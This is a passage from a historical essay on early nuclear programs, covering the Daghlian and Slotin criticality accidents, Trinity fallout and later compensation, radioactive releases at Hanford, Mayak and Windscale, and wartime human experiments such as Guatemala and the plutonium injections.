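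But the simple design was also more likely to explode by accident. A crash or fire on takeoff could have set off the uranium bomb at full strength. William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of it on the Pacific island of Tinian, saw several bombers crash and burn there the night before the Hiroshima mission. Groves had earlier opposed arming the bomb in flight because the work was delicate and the bomb bay cramped. Parsons decided to do it anyway, with the agreement of Groves's deputy on the island. He practiced for hours on the ground, then put in the conventional explosive charge after takeoff on August 6.

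This change caused no delay and protected thousands of people on Tinian from a possible nuclear explosion. The crew of the Nagasaki mission could not do the same because they had to take off with the plutonium bomb fully assembled. The test in New Mexico had shown that the bomb's design worked, but not what would happen if the plane crashed.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos, physicists measured how close a piece of plutonium was to a chain reaction by surrounding it with material that reflected neutrons back into it. They often did this by hand, adding a little at a time and listening to a neutron counter.

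On the night of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was building a wall of metal bricks around a plutonium core. He was alone except for a guard, although the rules required a second scientist. A radiation counter showed that one more brick would start a chain reaction. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the core. He pushed it off and took the wall apart by hand, but he had already received a fatal dose from the burst of radiation, and he died 25 days later.

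The laboratory responded with a safety committee and stricter rules, and began planning equipment for doing such experiments from a distance. Meanwhile, scientists kept doing them by hand. Enrico Fermi reportedly told the physicist Louis Slotin and his colleagues that they would be dead within a year if they kept doing one experiment the way they were doing it.

On May 21, 1946, Slotin was showing that experiment to a colleague about to take over his job, using the same core that had killed Daghlian. He had removed the spacers meant to keep two half shells of reflecting metal apart and was holding up the top one with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. He knocked it away at once, which limited the exposure of the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later.

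Los Alamos then stopped doing these experiments by hand, and operators ran them by remote control from a building about a quarter of a mile away. Wartime urgency cannot excuse either death, because Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident. The physicists had kept their wartime habits. Slotin's death was also easier to avoid than Daghlian's, because Daghlian's accident had already shown what one slip of the hand could do, and leaving the spacers in would have been only slightly less convenient.

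### The Trinity test

The test of the plutonium bomb, code-named Trinity, exposed far more people. The site had to be remote, but not too far from Los Alamos. The physicist Kenneth Bainbridge's group considered eight places in four states. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, the group also wanted flat ground, to limit the effects of the blast and make roads easier to build. The group chose a desert bombing range 56 kilometers southeast of Socorro, New Mexico, surrounded by farms and ranches.

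Planners paid little attention to fallout until a few months before the Trinity test. In June 1945 two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that dust drawn up into the cloud could come down as dangerous radioactive fallout. The project's doctors sent out teams to measure the radiation, and about 150 soldiers waited with vehicles to evacuate people if necessary. That year the doctors were also secretly injecting hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body handled it.

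The date of the Trinity test depended on diplomacy as well as the weather. Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he met Stalin and Churchill at the Potsdam conference, which opened on July 17. Jack Hubbard, the test's meteorologist, had recommended other dates. Thunderstorms arrived the night before the test, and rain could have washed the radioactive dust down onto a single place. Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the explosion from 4 a.m. and went ahead at 5:29, after the rain had stopped. Conant, who was watching, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

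The bomb stood on a tower only 30 meters high, so the fireball sucked up a lot of soil, and much of it fell nearby because the winds were light. A Los Alamos report published by the National Security Archive describes a contaminated strip about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide that was still fairly radioactive six weeks later. Monitors discovered only after the test that a family was living close to one of the most radioactive places.

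Nobody warned residents before the test, moved them afterward or told them about the danger to their health. *Fallout from the Trinity nuclear test* reports that the staff did not call for evacuations even though radiation exceeded the limits they had set in advance. It quotes an official Los Alamos history that attributes this to "wartime pressures to maintain secrecy and minimize legal claims". Louis Hempelmann, who ran the laboratory's health group, later said that a few people were probably overexposed but that nobody could prove it, and that the staff assumed they had got away with it.

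Secrecy was a good reason not to announce the test beforehand, but a weak one for not evacuating people afterward. Officials had already written a cover story that would explain an evacuation without mentioning a bomb. The Army told newspapers that an ammunition dump had exploded and that gas shells in it might make it necessary to evacuate a few civilians.

The same story could have justified telling families to avoid local milk and rainwater for a while. Much of the danger to children came from iodine-131, which passes into milk, collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. About 84 percent of the iodine had decayed by August 6, when Truman announced the bomb, so a useful warning had to come during the three weeks when the project was still secret.

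Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves on July 21 that the site was too small for another test of that size. He recommended a site with no residents for at least 150 miles around.

### How much radiation people received

The first detailed estimates of residents' radiation doses came from the National Cancer Institute 75 years later. In *Estimated Radiation Doses Received by New Mexico Residents*, Simon, Bouville and colleagues (2020) used radiation readings taken on the ground in the weeks after the test to estimate how much of each of 63 radioactive substances had fallen in each of the state's 721 voting precincts. They then asked older residents what people ate and drank in 1945 and calculated doses by age and ethnic group.

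A companion paper, *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico* (Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), reports the average thyroid dose in milligrays, a measure of the energy that tissue absorbs from radiation. Natural radiation gives most organs very roughly 1 milligray a year.

| Age in July 1945 | Five most affected counties | Other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 66 | 2.9 |
| 1–2 | 170 | 11 |
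| 3–7 | 130 | 7.4 |
| 8–12 | 91 | 5.2 |
| 13–17 | 68 | 4.0 |
| Adult | 39 | 2.2 |

Other organs received much less. In the same five counties, the average adult dose to the bone marrow was 3.5 milligrays.

Cahoon and colleagues used these doses to estimate how many extra cancers the fallout would cause by 2034 among the 581,489 people living in New Mexico at the time. Their 90 percent ranges were 80 to 530 extra thyroid cancers, 210 to 460 other solid cancers and up to 10 leukemias. Without the test, the same people would have had about 183,000 solid cancers, not counting thyroid and most skin cancers, so the fallout adds at most about one for every 400. In the five most affected counties, however, it accounts for 17 to 58 percent of all thyroid cancers.

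These ranges are wide, and they leave out some sources of error. The risk per unit of dose comes mainly from studies of Japanese bomb survivors, who received their radiation much faster than people exposed to the fallout did. The study covers only cancer and only doses from the first year, and it does not apply to the Navajo Nation. Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, a campaign group, objects in *National Cancer Institute Continues Federal Government’s False Narrative about Trinity Test* that the researchers interviewed only 210 people about life in the 1940s. That is a small sample, but the scarcity of readings from 1945 is probably a bigger problem, because doses depended more on where the fallout landed than on what people ate.

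Critics often cite a CDC finding, reported by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), that exposure rates in public areas reached 10,000 times the level now allowed. Radiation from fresh fallout fades quickly, so a high early reading does not mean that people's total dose was 10,000 times the limit. It does show that leaving home for a few days could have helped a great deal.

Researchers can no longer study the exposed people directly, because nobody kept track of who they were or whether they fell ill. Secrecy also deprived later researchers of the best evidence, because officials who had told the residents nothing could hardly ask them to report illnesses.

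Some of the fallout from New Mexico reached 46 states within ten days, according to *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026), which combined historical weather data with a model of how particles drift. Repeating the calculation with ten slightly different versions of the weather gave 45 or 46 states each time. The maps show where radioactive material landed, not what dose anyone received, so they do not change the cancer estimates. They do fit evidence from 1945, when packaging made in Indiana and Iowa for X-ray film turned out to be radioactive.

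### Compensation after 80 years

People who lived near nuclear tests or worked in the uranium industry later sued the government for failing to warn them. Appeals courts dismissed the suits, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, and Congress responded with a compensation law in 1990. The law, which expired in 2024, covered people downwind of the Nevada tests but not those near Trinity.

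Congress revived the law in July 2025. It now covers Trinity's victims for the first time, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). People qualify if they spent one year in New Mexico between September 24, 1944, and November 6, 1962, and later developed one of the listed cancers. The payment is $100,000, which survivors can claim if the person has died. The Justice Department does not require claimants to prove that radiation caused the illness.

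That rule means the government will pay many people whose cancer had another cause. If the National Cancer Institute's estimates are roughly right, most New Mexicans who qualify would have become ill even without Trinity, although the law also covers fallout from the Nevada tests. But doctors cannot tell which cancers came from radiation, so requiring proof would have excluded nearly everyone, including the people the test harmed. The government had also made proof harder to find by keeping the danger secret.

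The Albuquerque Journal reports an official estimate of $7.7 billion for the expanded program. By November 17, 2026, people across the country had filed more than 67,000 claims under the renewed law, and the Justice Department (2026) had approved over 14,000 of them and awarded more than $1 billion. Those totals also cover claims from uranium workers, test participants and people who lived near Manhattan Project waste. Claims are due by December 31, 2027, when someone born on the day of the Trinity test will be 82.

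## Plutonium after 1945: Hanford, Mayak and Windscale

After Japan surrendered, Hanford kept making plutonium until 1987, and the Soviet Union and Britain built plants of their own, at Mayak in the southern Urals and at Windscale on the northwest coast of England. All three plants began with methods that only an emergency could justify, and officials then had to decide how long to keep using them.

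### Why used fuel has to cool

Fuel fresh from a reactor contains many short-lived radioactive isotopes. The most dangerous to Hanford's neighbors was iodine-131, which had also fallen on New Mexico's pastures after the Trinity test. Workers dissolved the fuel in nitric acid to extract the plutonium, and most of the iodine still in it escaped up a 200-foot stack. The simplest protection was to leave the fuel under water while the iodine decayed. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so 1/32 of it remains after 40 days and 1/4,096 after 96 days. Waiting the extra eight weeks cut the release by a factor of 128.

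A longer wait delays the first plutonium but does not lower a plant's yearly output once enough fuel is in storage. Eight weeks mattered a great deal in the spring of 1945, when the first bombs depended on the first batches, but they mattered much less for a plant that would run for decades.

*Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb, 1993) reconstructs the daily work of Hanford's two processing plants for the official study of radiation doses. At one of them, the monthly average cooling time stayed between 33 and 53 days until the end of 1945, then rose to 73 days in January 1946 and almost 100 by December 1947. The table gives the two plants' combined releases in curies (one curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second).

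| Year | Iodine-131 released (curies) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 (December only) | 2,100 | 0.3% |
| 1945 | 555,000 | 81% |
| 1946 | 96,000 | 14% |
| 1947 | 32,000 | 5% |
| Total | 685,000 | |

About 60 percent of these releases, which are often described as wartime releases, came after the war had ended. Heeb's monthly figures from September 1945 onward add up to about 409,000 curies. The worst month was October 1945, when 92,000 curies went up the stacks. One of the plants dissolved 54 tons of fuel that month, up from 32 in August, and still let it cool for only about 40 days. Hanford's managers kept the short wartime cooling time for several months after the reason for it had gone.

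The totals are estimates, though good ones. The study first used monthly averages and arrived at 406,000 curies. Researchers then found old plant records in a warehouse and lowered their figure for the average cooling time by 2.1 days, which alone raised the estimated release by a fifth. Heeb also concluded that more of the iodine had escaped than first assumed, and that the early fuel had come from the most active part of each reactor. An expert committee called the approach sound in the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions*, but noted that some of its assumptions tended to overstate the release.

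Hanford's specialists recognized early that iodine was the most urgent hazard, but secrecy limited what they could do about it. During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation, and Groves refused because it would wreck the project's security. In 1946 Karl Herde, a Hanford biologist, toured nearby farms as "Dr. George Herd of the Department of Agriculture", escorted by two security agents. He pretended to test a device for judging the health of livestock and held a radiation detector against the animals' throats while the agents distracted the farmers. ACHRE, a committee that President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate secret radiation experiments, published Herde's account.

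The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over from the Army in January 1947 and had a panel review safety at its plants. The panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." From 1948 Hanford passed its exhaust through scrubbers and filters, and by 1949 daily iodine releases had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The public did not know about the iodine, so no law or protest forced this change.

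### The Green Run

The improvement was so great that it hindered an intelligence project. In September 1949 American instruments picked up debris from the first Soviet nuclear test. The Air Force now wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they gave off. But its aircraft had failed to detect Hanford from more than two miles away in practice flights. On October 25 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which by then operated Hanford, agreed to release more radioactive gas from the plant.

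The release, known as the Green Run, began on the night of December 2. Workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, so a quarter of its iodine-131 remained, and they switched off the scrubbers. ACHRE puts the release at about 8,000 curies of iodine. An analysis in the Technical Steering Panel's *Source Term Subcommittee* first gave 11,000 curies, and a document found later gave about 9,000, with a likely range of 3,600 to 14,400. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives a total of almost 28,000 curies, which apparently includes the xenon gas that escaped.

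The plan called for steady wind and for the gas to thin out before it reached the ground. The weather did not meet these conditions, but Jack Healy, the Hanford scientist who had to decide, went ahead with the release. The cloud hung over the area for several days. Iodine levels on nearby vegetation were up to 400 times what Hanford then considered safe for livestock over the long term. The monitoring equipment became so contaminated that staff had trouble distinguishing its radioactivity from that of the surroundings. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the risk to personnel negligible but wrote that his radiation safety staff would resist another such release.

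The instruments detected gas from the Green Run more than 100 miles away, but ACHRE found little sign that anyone used the results. The Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence never mention the release, and a 1952 AEC report on how to detect plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead.

Secrecy about the purpose was reasonable, because the Soviet Union could have hidden its gases if it had known Americans were looking for them. But ACHRE points out that a government can keep a purpose secret and still warn people of a hazard. Hanford's neighbors could have stayed indoors, for example. A warning would still have missed the main danger, which came from milk, because scientists did not yet know about it.

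### The records and the cleanup

Hanford's neighbors learned about the releases in 1986. After public pressure and requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the Department of Energy began to publish Hanford records, which eventually ran to tens of thousands of pages, according to CDC's *HTDS Guide*. Goodman, who studied intentional releases, writes that the government did not acknowledge the Green Run's intelligence purpose until 1993.

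The records led to the dose study and to a separate study of thyroid disease, which ended in 2002. Its researchers examined about 3,400 people born near Hanford in the early 1940s and found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. They could have missed a small effect, because the dose estimates relied partly on what families remembered, decades later, about their milk. By then many residents no longer believed the government's scientists. One farmer told ACHRE about a "death mile" near his home, where he said every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer.

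Hanford's other waste is a much larger problem. Iodine escaped at once, but workers could store most of the rest in underground tanks and deal with it later. In its latest detailed estimate, from April 2025, the Department of Energy put the cost of finishing the cleanup at between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, on top of $65 billion already spent (Exchange Monitor, *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*). Even the lower figure is about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Exchange Monitor's *Final SRS, Hanford cleanups remain far into future* reports that the department, in its 2027 budget documents, still expects the work to end between 2086 and 2100.

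Most of this bill comes from four decades of Cold War production rather than from the war. But wartime engineers chose to store waste in tanks as a temporary measure, and their successors kept doing so.

### Mayak

The Soviet emergency began just as the American one ended. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge of a committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. Mayak's first reactor started up in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949.

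Early in 1949, the staff at Mayak had to empty the reactor because its tubes had corroded. The reactor held much of the Soviet Union's uranium, and replacing the fuel would have taken months. To save the radioactive fuel, workers pulled it out through the top of the reactor into the hall where they stood. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb program, worked among them.

Workers also received such doses outside accidents. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, the average worker received around 200 milligrays a year or more until 1953. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* gives an average of 300 millisieverts for 1951 (practically equal to 300 milligrays for gamma rays). Today's international limit for workers averages 20 millisieverts a year. About 17 percent of the workers in the skin cancer study eventually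 accumulated more than 1,000 millisieverts, and *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* reports 43 workers with acute radiation sickness.

*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* attributes the exposure at Mayak to "inadequate knowledge of the radioactive materials." This is plausible for plutonium dust, since Mayak did not systematically test workers' urine for plutonium until the early 1970s, but it is a poor explanation for the gamma exposure. *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence* reports that Mayak measured each worker's external dose from the beginning, so its managers had the readings when they kept production going.

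Hanford stored its most radioactive liquid waste in tanks from the start, whereas Mayak poured much of its into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from. By the usual estimate, about 2.75 million curies went into the river between 1949 and 1956, most of it in 1950 and 1951. After a survey in 1951, Mayak began sending its most radioactive waste to a lake with no outlet. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away from the river without telling them the real reason.

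By 1957 Mayak also stored waste in cooled tanks. One tank's cooling system failed and nobody repaired it. The waste dried out into a mixture of explosive salts and blew up on September 29 of that year, releasing about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but the wind carried about a tenth up to 300 kilometers. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. The authorities evacuated about 1,000 people in the first days and about 10,000 in all over nearly two years.

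Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the 1957 explosion at Mayak in a British magazine in 1976. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of an accident years earlier but had not published them. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

### Windscale

Britain had helped to build the American bomb, but in 1946 Congress cut off the exchange of atomic secrets, and the British government decided to make its own plutonium. Its engineers rejected a water-cooled reactor like Hanford's because the chain reaction could speed up if the water was lost, and Britain had no site remote enough to make that risk acceptable. They chose instead to cool the reactors with air, blown through the graphite and out of a tall chimney. The two Windscale reactors, or piles, started up in 1950 and 1951.

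The Windscale design had less spare capacity than Hanford's, which had hundreds of extra fuel channels. The aluminum cans around the fuel absorbed more neutrons than the designers had allowed for, so workers trimmed the cooling fins on the cans by hand. Demand grew after the government decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb, which it wanted to test before an international ban on testing. The bomb program needed tritium, a form of hydrogen, as well as plutonium. To make tritium, the staff loaded the piles with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily, and later used thinner cans for the cartridges to increase output.

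Graphite under neutron bombardment also stores energy, which it can release suddenly as heat. Operators periodically released this energy by warming the pile with the fans turned down. Each release interrupted production, and managers had lengthened the interval between releases.

On October 7, 1957, operators began the ninth such treatment on Pile No. 1. The temperature seemed to be falling too early, so the next morning they heated the pile again. Their thermometers were in the right places for normal running but not for this procedure, and parts of the pile were much hotter than the readings showed. A fuel can or one of the lithium cartridges burst and caught fire. The staff discovered the fire on October 10, when they looked into the pile and saw glowing metal. Carbon dioxide did not put it out. The next day they pumped in water, despite the risk of an explosion, and shut off the air,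 and the fire died down.

Nobody had specifically foreseen the accident, but filters at the top of the chimney caught much of the radioactive dust. John Cockcroft, the physicist who directed Britain's atomic research, had insisted on them after construction had begun, so the builders had to put them about 400 feet up. Engineers called them "Cockcroft's Folly". Cockcroft had reportedly been alarmed by news of uranium particles around a reactor at Oak Ridge, but the particles turned out to have come from another building.

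The Windscale filters were much less effective against iodine vapor. Officials estimated that the fire released 20,000 curies of iodine-131, and a reanalysis fifty years later more than doubled that figure. Even the higher estimate is about half of what Hanford routinely released in October 1945. By 1957, though, scientists knew that milk could carry iodine-131 to people. Within days the authorities banned milk from farms near Windscale, and soon extended the ban to 200 square miles. Later researchers attributed perhaps 240 cancers to the fire, but without the ban children would have received much larger doses.

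William Penney, who led Britain's bomb program, finished an inquiry into the fire by October 26. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a shortened account and withheld the full report, which came out only in 1988. He was trying to persuade Washington to share nuclear secrets again and feared that a frank account of poor management would turn Congress against the idea. He succeeded in that aim when the two countries signed an agreement in July 1958. The pile's operators bore the blame, because the published account emphasized their errors of judgment and said little about the demands of the hydrogen bomb program.

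### Deadlines, oversight and disclosure

| | Deadline | Oversight | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | The war, then the arms race | Army; from 1947 the AEC, which owned the plant | Records from 1986 |
| Mayak | Catching up with the American bomb | The weapons program itself | Explosion admitted in 1989 |
| Windscale | A hydrogen bomb before a test ban | The government's own atomic agencies | Fire announced at once, full report in 1988 |

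None of the deadlines at the three plants included an end date for emergency practices. Hanford improved first, partly because the United States already had bombs and could wait for its plutonium. The AEC's review also meant that someone had to ask whether the old risks were still justified. But the AEC wanted the plutonium too, and in 1949 it could suspend its own precautions without having to convince anyone outside the government. Britain created a separate nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale fire, though at first it covered only commercial reactors.

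Windscale is also the best evidence that officials could warn people without giving away military secrets. The Soviet Union learned nothing from the milk ban about how to make a hydrogen bomb. Mayak's managers could have told villagers to stop drinking from the Techa, but they would have had to admit that there was a plant upstream.

### From weapons to power stations

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept American companies from freely using what they had learned at Hanford to build power stations. It gave the AEC ownership of all reactor fuel and nearly all reactors, and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the AEC decided otherwise. The act also restricted patents and cut Britain off from American atomic information.

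Congress rewrote the law in 1954, after President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. Companies could now build and own reactors under license, obtain patents and see much more of the government's data, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. The AEC had to both promote the new industry and regulate its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, so in 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised government money for damage beyond what insurers would pay.

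The first American reactors for power stations came from the Navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover's group needed an engine small enough for a submarine and chose a compact reactor cooled by ordinary water under high pressure. This design needed enriched uranium because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to work, and the United States already had enrichment plants from the bomb program. The country's first full-scale civilian nuclear station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957, with a reactor that Rickover's group had originally planned for an aircraft carrier. Most of the world's power reactors now use a version of that design. Critics argue that the Navy's head start shut out designs that might have suited power companies better. The head start also meant that utilities were buying a type of reactor that crews had already run for years.

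Britain had little enriched uranium to spare, so it stayed with reactors that used natural uranium and graphite. Calder Hall, next to Windscale, began supplying the public grid in 1956, but its main purpose in the early years was to make plutonium. It cooled its reactors with carbon dioxide in a closed circuit instead of blowing air through them and up a chimney, as Windscale did.

The Soviet Union adapted the water-cooled graphite design of its plutonium reactors to generate electricity, first in a small station at Obninsk in 1954 and later in the large reactors at Chernobyl. The chain reaction in the Chernobyl reactors could speed up as cooling water was lost. This weakness had put British engineers off such designs in the 1940s, and it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986. Hanford's last plutonium reactor, which had also supplied electricity since 1966, used graphite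 and water too, though its design differed in important ways. After Chernobyl the Department of Energy reviewed its safety, shut it down for repairs in January 1987 and never restarted it.

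## Experiments on prisoners and patients

Trials on people can be the slowest part of medical research, because doctors have to wait for patients with the right illness. CMR's penicillin trials depended on such patients. Researchers could save time by making healthy people ill, as Fairley did with his military volunteers at Cairns, or by giving patients a substance unrelated to their treatment. Between 1943 and 1948, American researchers used these methods on prisoners in Indiana and Illinois, hospital patients in four American cities, and prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients in Guatemala.

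### Gonorrhea at Terre Haute

In 1942 the armed forces were still using a method about thirty years old to prevent gonorrhea. After sex, a man injected a silver compound into his penis. Men disliked it, and there was little evidence that it worked. Joseph Moore, who chaired the National Research Council's subcommittee on venereal diseases, expected 350,000 new cases a year in the forces and 7 million lost days of duty, equal to about 19,000 men absent all year. His subcommittee wanted to infect people on purpose and test better methods on them.

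*"Ethically Impossible"* (2011), a report by the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues that President Obama requested, describes how Richards, the head of CMR, insisted on volunteers who had heard a full account of the risks and signed a statement. Moore's subcommittee was left with prisoners after ruling out psychiatric patients, because they could not consent, and soldiers, because the forces would not want to spare them and could not keep them away from women for six months.

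Several officials worried about lawsuits and publicity. The president of the American Medical Association voted against the plan because he thought the details would reach "a very unscrupulous lawyer". Bush consulted the Justice Department, where Attorney General Francis Biddle and a colleague concluded that the problem was political, not legal. James Bennett, the director of federal prisons, agreed to a $100 payment but forbade any promise of a pardon. He also wanted the work kept secret so it would not upset other prisoners.

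The draft consent form used slang such as "clap" alongside the medical terms. It described how doctors would apply the bacteria and warned that treatment might fail or have side effects. Work began at the federal penitentiary in Terre Haute, Indiana, in September 1943, and 241 prisoners took part. OSRD and the Public Health Service shared the cost. John Mahoney of the Public Health Service directed the project, and John Cutler, a 28-year-old doctor, worked at the prison. Each prisoner received a letter of commendation to the parole board, though the records don't show whether the prisoners knew about the letters beforehand.

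The researchers could not infect the men reliably, so they could not test a preventive. If every unprotected man catches gonorrhea, ten protected men staying healthy is strong evidence that the protection works. But if only one in five catches it, ten men using a worthless preventive would all stay healthy 11 percent of the time.

After five months, Mahoney doubted that more work would help. Moore's subcommittee told him to continue, because it thought the opportunity would not return without another war. He stopped in July 1944 without finding out whether the silver compound worked, and the team published its failure in January 1946. According to the University of Virginia, the men had risked an unpleasant infection and its complications, with a promise of immediate treatment.

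### Guatemala

Mahoney and Cutler regarded the work as unfinished. Sex work was legal in Guatemala, and Cutler planned to have infected women pass diseases to prisoners, which he called "normal exposure". The Public Health Service funded the experiments, partly through a National Institute of Health grant to the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, and the Guatemalan government provided staff and buildings. Moore chaired the panel that approved the research.

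Between July 1946 and December 1948, Cutler's team exposed 1,308 people to syphilis, gonorrhea or chancroid, a disease that causes genital ulcers. The subjects included psychiatric patients, the group that Moore's subcommittee had ruled out in 1943. The researchers did not obtain their subjects' consent, and they recorded some form of treatment for only 678, about half. In most cases they also infected the sex workers. They carried out diagnostic tests, some of which involved puncturing the spine, on another 5,128 people, including children.

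Yee reports in *Bioethics commission rules Guatemalan STD research unethical* that the commission found evidence of 83 deaths but could not determine how many the experiments had caused. One woman's eyes filled with pus from gonorrhea within days of an exposure, and she died six months later.

The researchers knew that other people would object. In April 1947, when Cutler was about to inject people with syphilis to test a preventive, the science editor of *The New York Times* wrote that such an experiment would be "ethically impossible." The commission judged Cutler and his colleagues by their own earlier conduct, since they had asked for consent in Indiana only three years before.

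The deliberate infections stopped around the time Cutler left Guatemala in late 1948, though follow-up tests continued until 1953. The team did not publish the infection experiments. Cutler gave his papers to the University of Pittsburgh in 1990, and the historian Susan Reverby found them there in 2003. She presented her findings in May 2010, and Obama apologized to Guatemala's president that October.

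### Malaria at Stateville

In March 1944 doctors from the University of Chicago began infecting prisoners at Stateville penitentiary in Illinois with malaria to test new drugs for the armed forces. Several hundred men took part during the 1940s, and the results helped researchers compare chloroquine with older drugs. According to *Making Willing Bodies* (Harcourt, 2011), Alf Alving, who led the work, told the prisoners that "we were losing far more men to malaria than to enemy bullets". In some campaigns malaria did put far more men in hospital than combat did, but a prisoner could easily have taken "losing" to mean deaths, and malaria killed far fewer soldiers than combat.

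Some of the drugs had severe side effects. The historian Comfort writes that prisoners also worked as technicians, applying infected mosquitoes to one another, handing out the drugs and recording the results. They helped decide who could join and who might earn early parole by taking part.

These experiments were not secret. An Associated Press photograph from June 1945, reprinted with Stobbe's *Past medical testing on humans revealed* (2011), shows Army doctors exposing men to mosquitoes in the prison's malaria ward. Newspapers and magazines praised the prisoners for helping the war effort.

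The publicity also reached Nuremberg, where an American court tried 23 people for medical crimes in Nazi Germany, including lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Defense lawyers argued that research in American prisons was ethically no different. The American Medical Association had chosen Andrew Ivy, an Illinois physician, as the prosecution's medical consultant. *Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners* (Harkness, 1996) found that Ivy encouraged the Illinois governor, Dwight Green, to appoint a committee on prison research and then chaired it. Ivy testified that the American research was ethically ideal and cited the committee's authority, although the committee had never met.

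The lawyers' comparison was still poor, because the camp doctors' victims could not refuse, and many died in experiments that the doctors expected to be fatal. But the lawyers had raised a fair question about how freely any prisoner can consent, and Ivy answered it by presenting his own opinion as a committee's. After the trial, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the Green committee's report, and supporters of prison research cited it for years.

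The trial also produced clearer rules. *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy* recounts that the American Medical Association had no written rules on human experiments until it adopted three that Ivy proposed. They required voluntary consent, prior animal tests and proper medical protection. In 1947 the court convicted 16 of the defendants and set out ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code, which begin with voluntary consent.

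Research at Stateville continued long after the war, partly on primaquine, a drug that clears vivax malaria from the liver. Primaquine made some people seriously ill. Alving's team began recruiting Black prisoners in 1950 to find out why, and gave them large doses. In up to 10 percent of the Black subjects, the drug destroyed red blood cells faster than the body could replace them, which caused pain, nausea and sometimes failing kidneys. In 1956 the team traced the reaction to an inherited shortage of an enzyme called G6PD, which helps protect red blood cells from damage.

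This was one of the first clear explanations of how genes can make a drug dangerous, and doctors can now test for the shortage before prescribing primaquine. At least 80 prisoners who were sensitive to the drug took part in the studies, according to The Microbiologist, reporting on research by the ethicists Hannah Allen and James Tabery. The scientists who ran the studies paid Black prisoners less than white ones, published information that could identify them and recruited some of their relatives.

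### Plutonium in hospital patients

An accident at Los Alamos led to the plutonium injections. In August 1944 a vial burst and sprayed acid containing plutonium into the face and mouth of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist. Hempelmann, the laboratory's health director, pumped Mastick's stomach but had no way to measure how much plutonium was left in his body. This was a concern because hundreds of people would soon be handling plutonium, and some workers who had swallowed small amounts of radium while painting watch dials had later developed bone cancer.

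Doctors could measure plutonium in a worker's urine, but they did not know what fraction of the plutonium in the body came out each day. To find out, they needed to give people a known dose and collect what they excreted. Suppose, to simplify, that a patient excretes 0.01 percent of the dose on a certain day after the injection. A worker who excretes 0.0001 micrograms (millionths of a gram) on the same day after an accident probably took in about 1 microgram.

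The need for human data was urgent. ACHRE reports that by March 1945, estimates based on animals suggested that some Los Alamos workers had already absorbed a microgram or more of plutonium. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor, the AEC, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium: eleven in Rochester, New York, three in Chicago, three in California and one in Oak Ridge. The doctors expected no immediate illness but knew that cancer might appear ten or twenty years later, which they hoped to avoid by choosing patients unlikely to live that long.

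That safeguard was unreliable because some patients lived for more than twenty years and doctors had misdiagnosed others. The Oak Ridge patient, Ebb Cade, was in his early fifties and apparently healthy apart from the injuries that had hospitalized him. ACHRE could not establish that the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, although doctors later saw bone changes of unclear significance in at least two survivors. Researchers in Rochester also injected six patients with uranium, raising the dose until they detected slight damage.

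What patients were told varied by hospital. A doctor who said he had injected Cade reported that nobody had asked for Cade's consent. An investigator at Chicago recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit, which wrongly suggested that it might help them. ACHRE found no sign that any of the plutonium patients in Rochester knew about the experiment. Compartmentalization made honest explanations harder, because many of the physicians did not know exactly what they were injecting, according to the Nuclear Museum.

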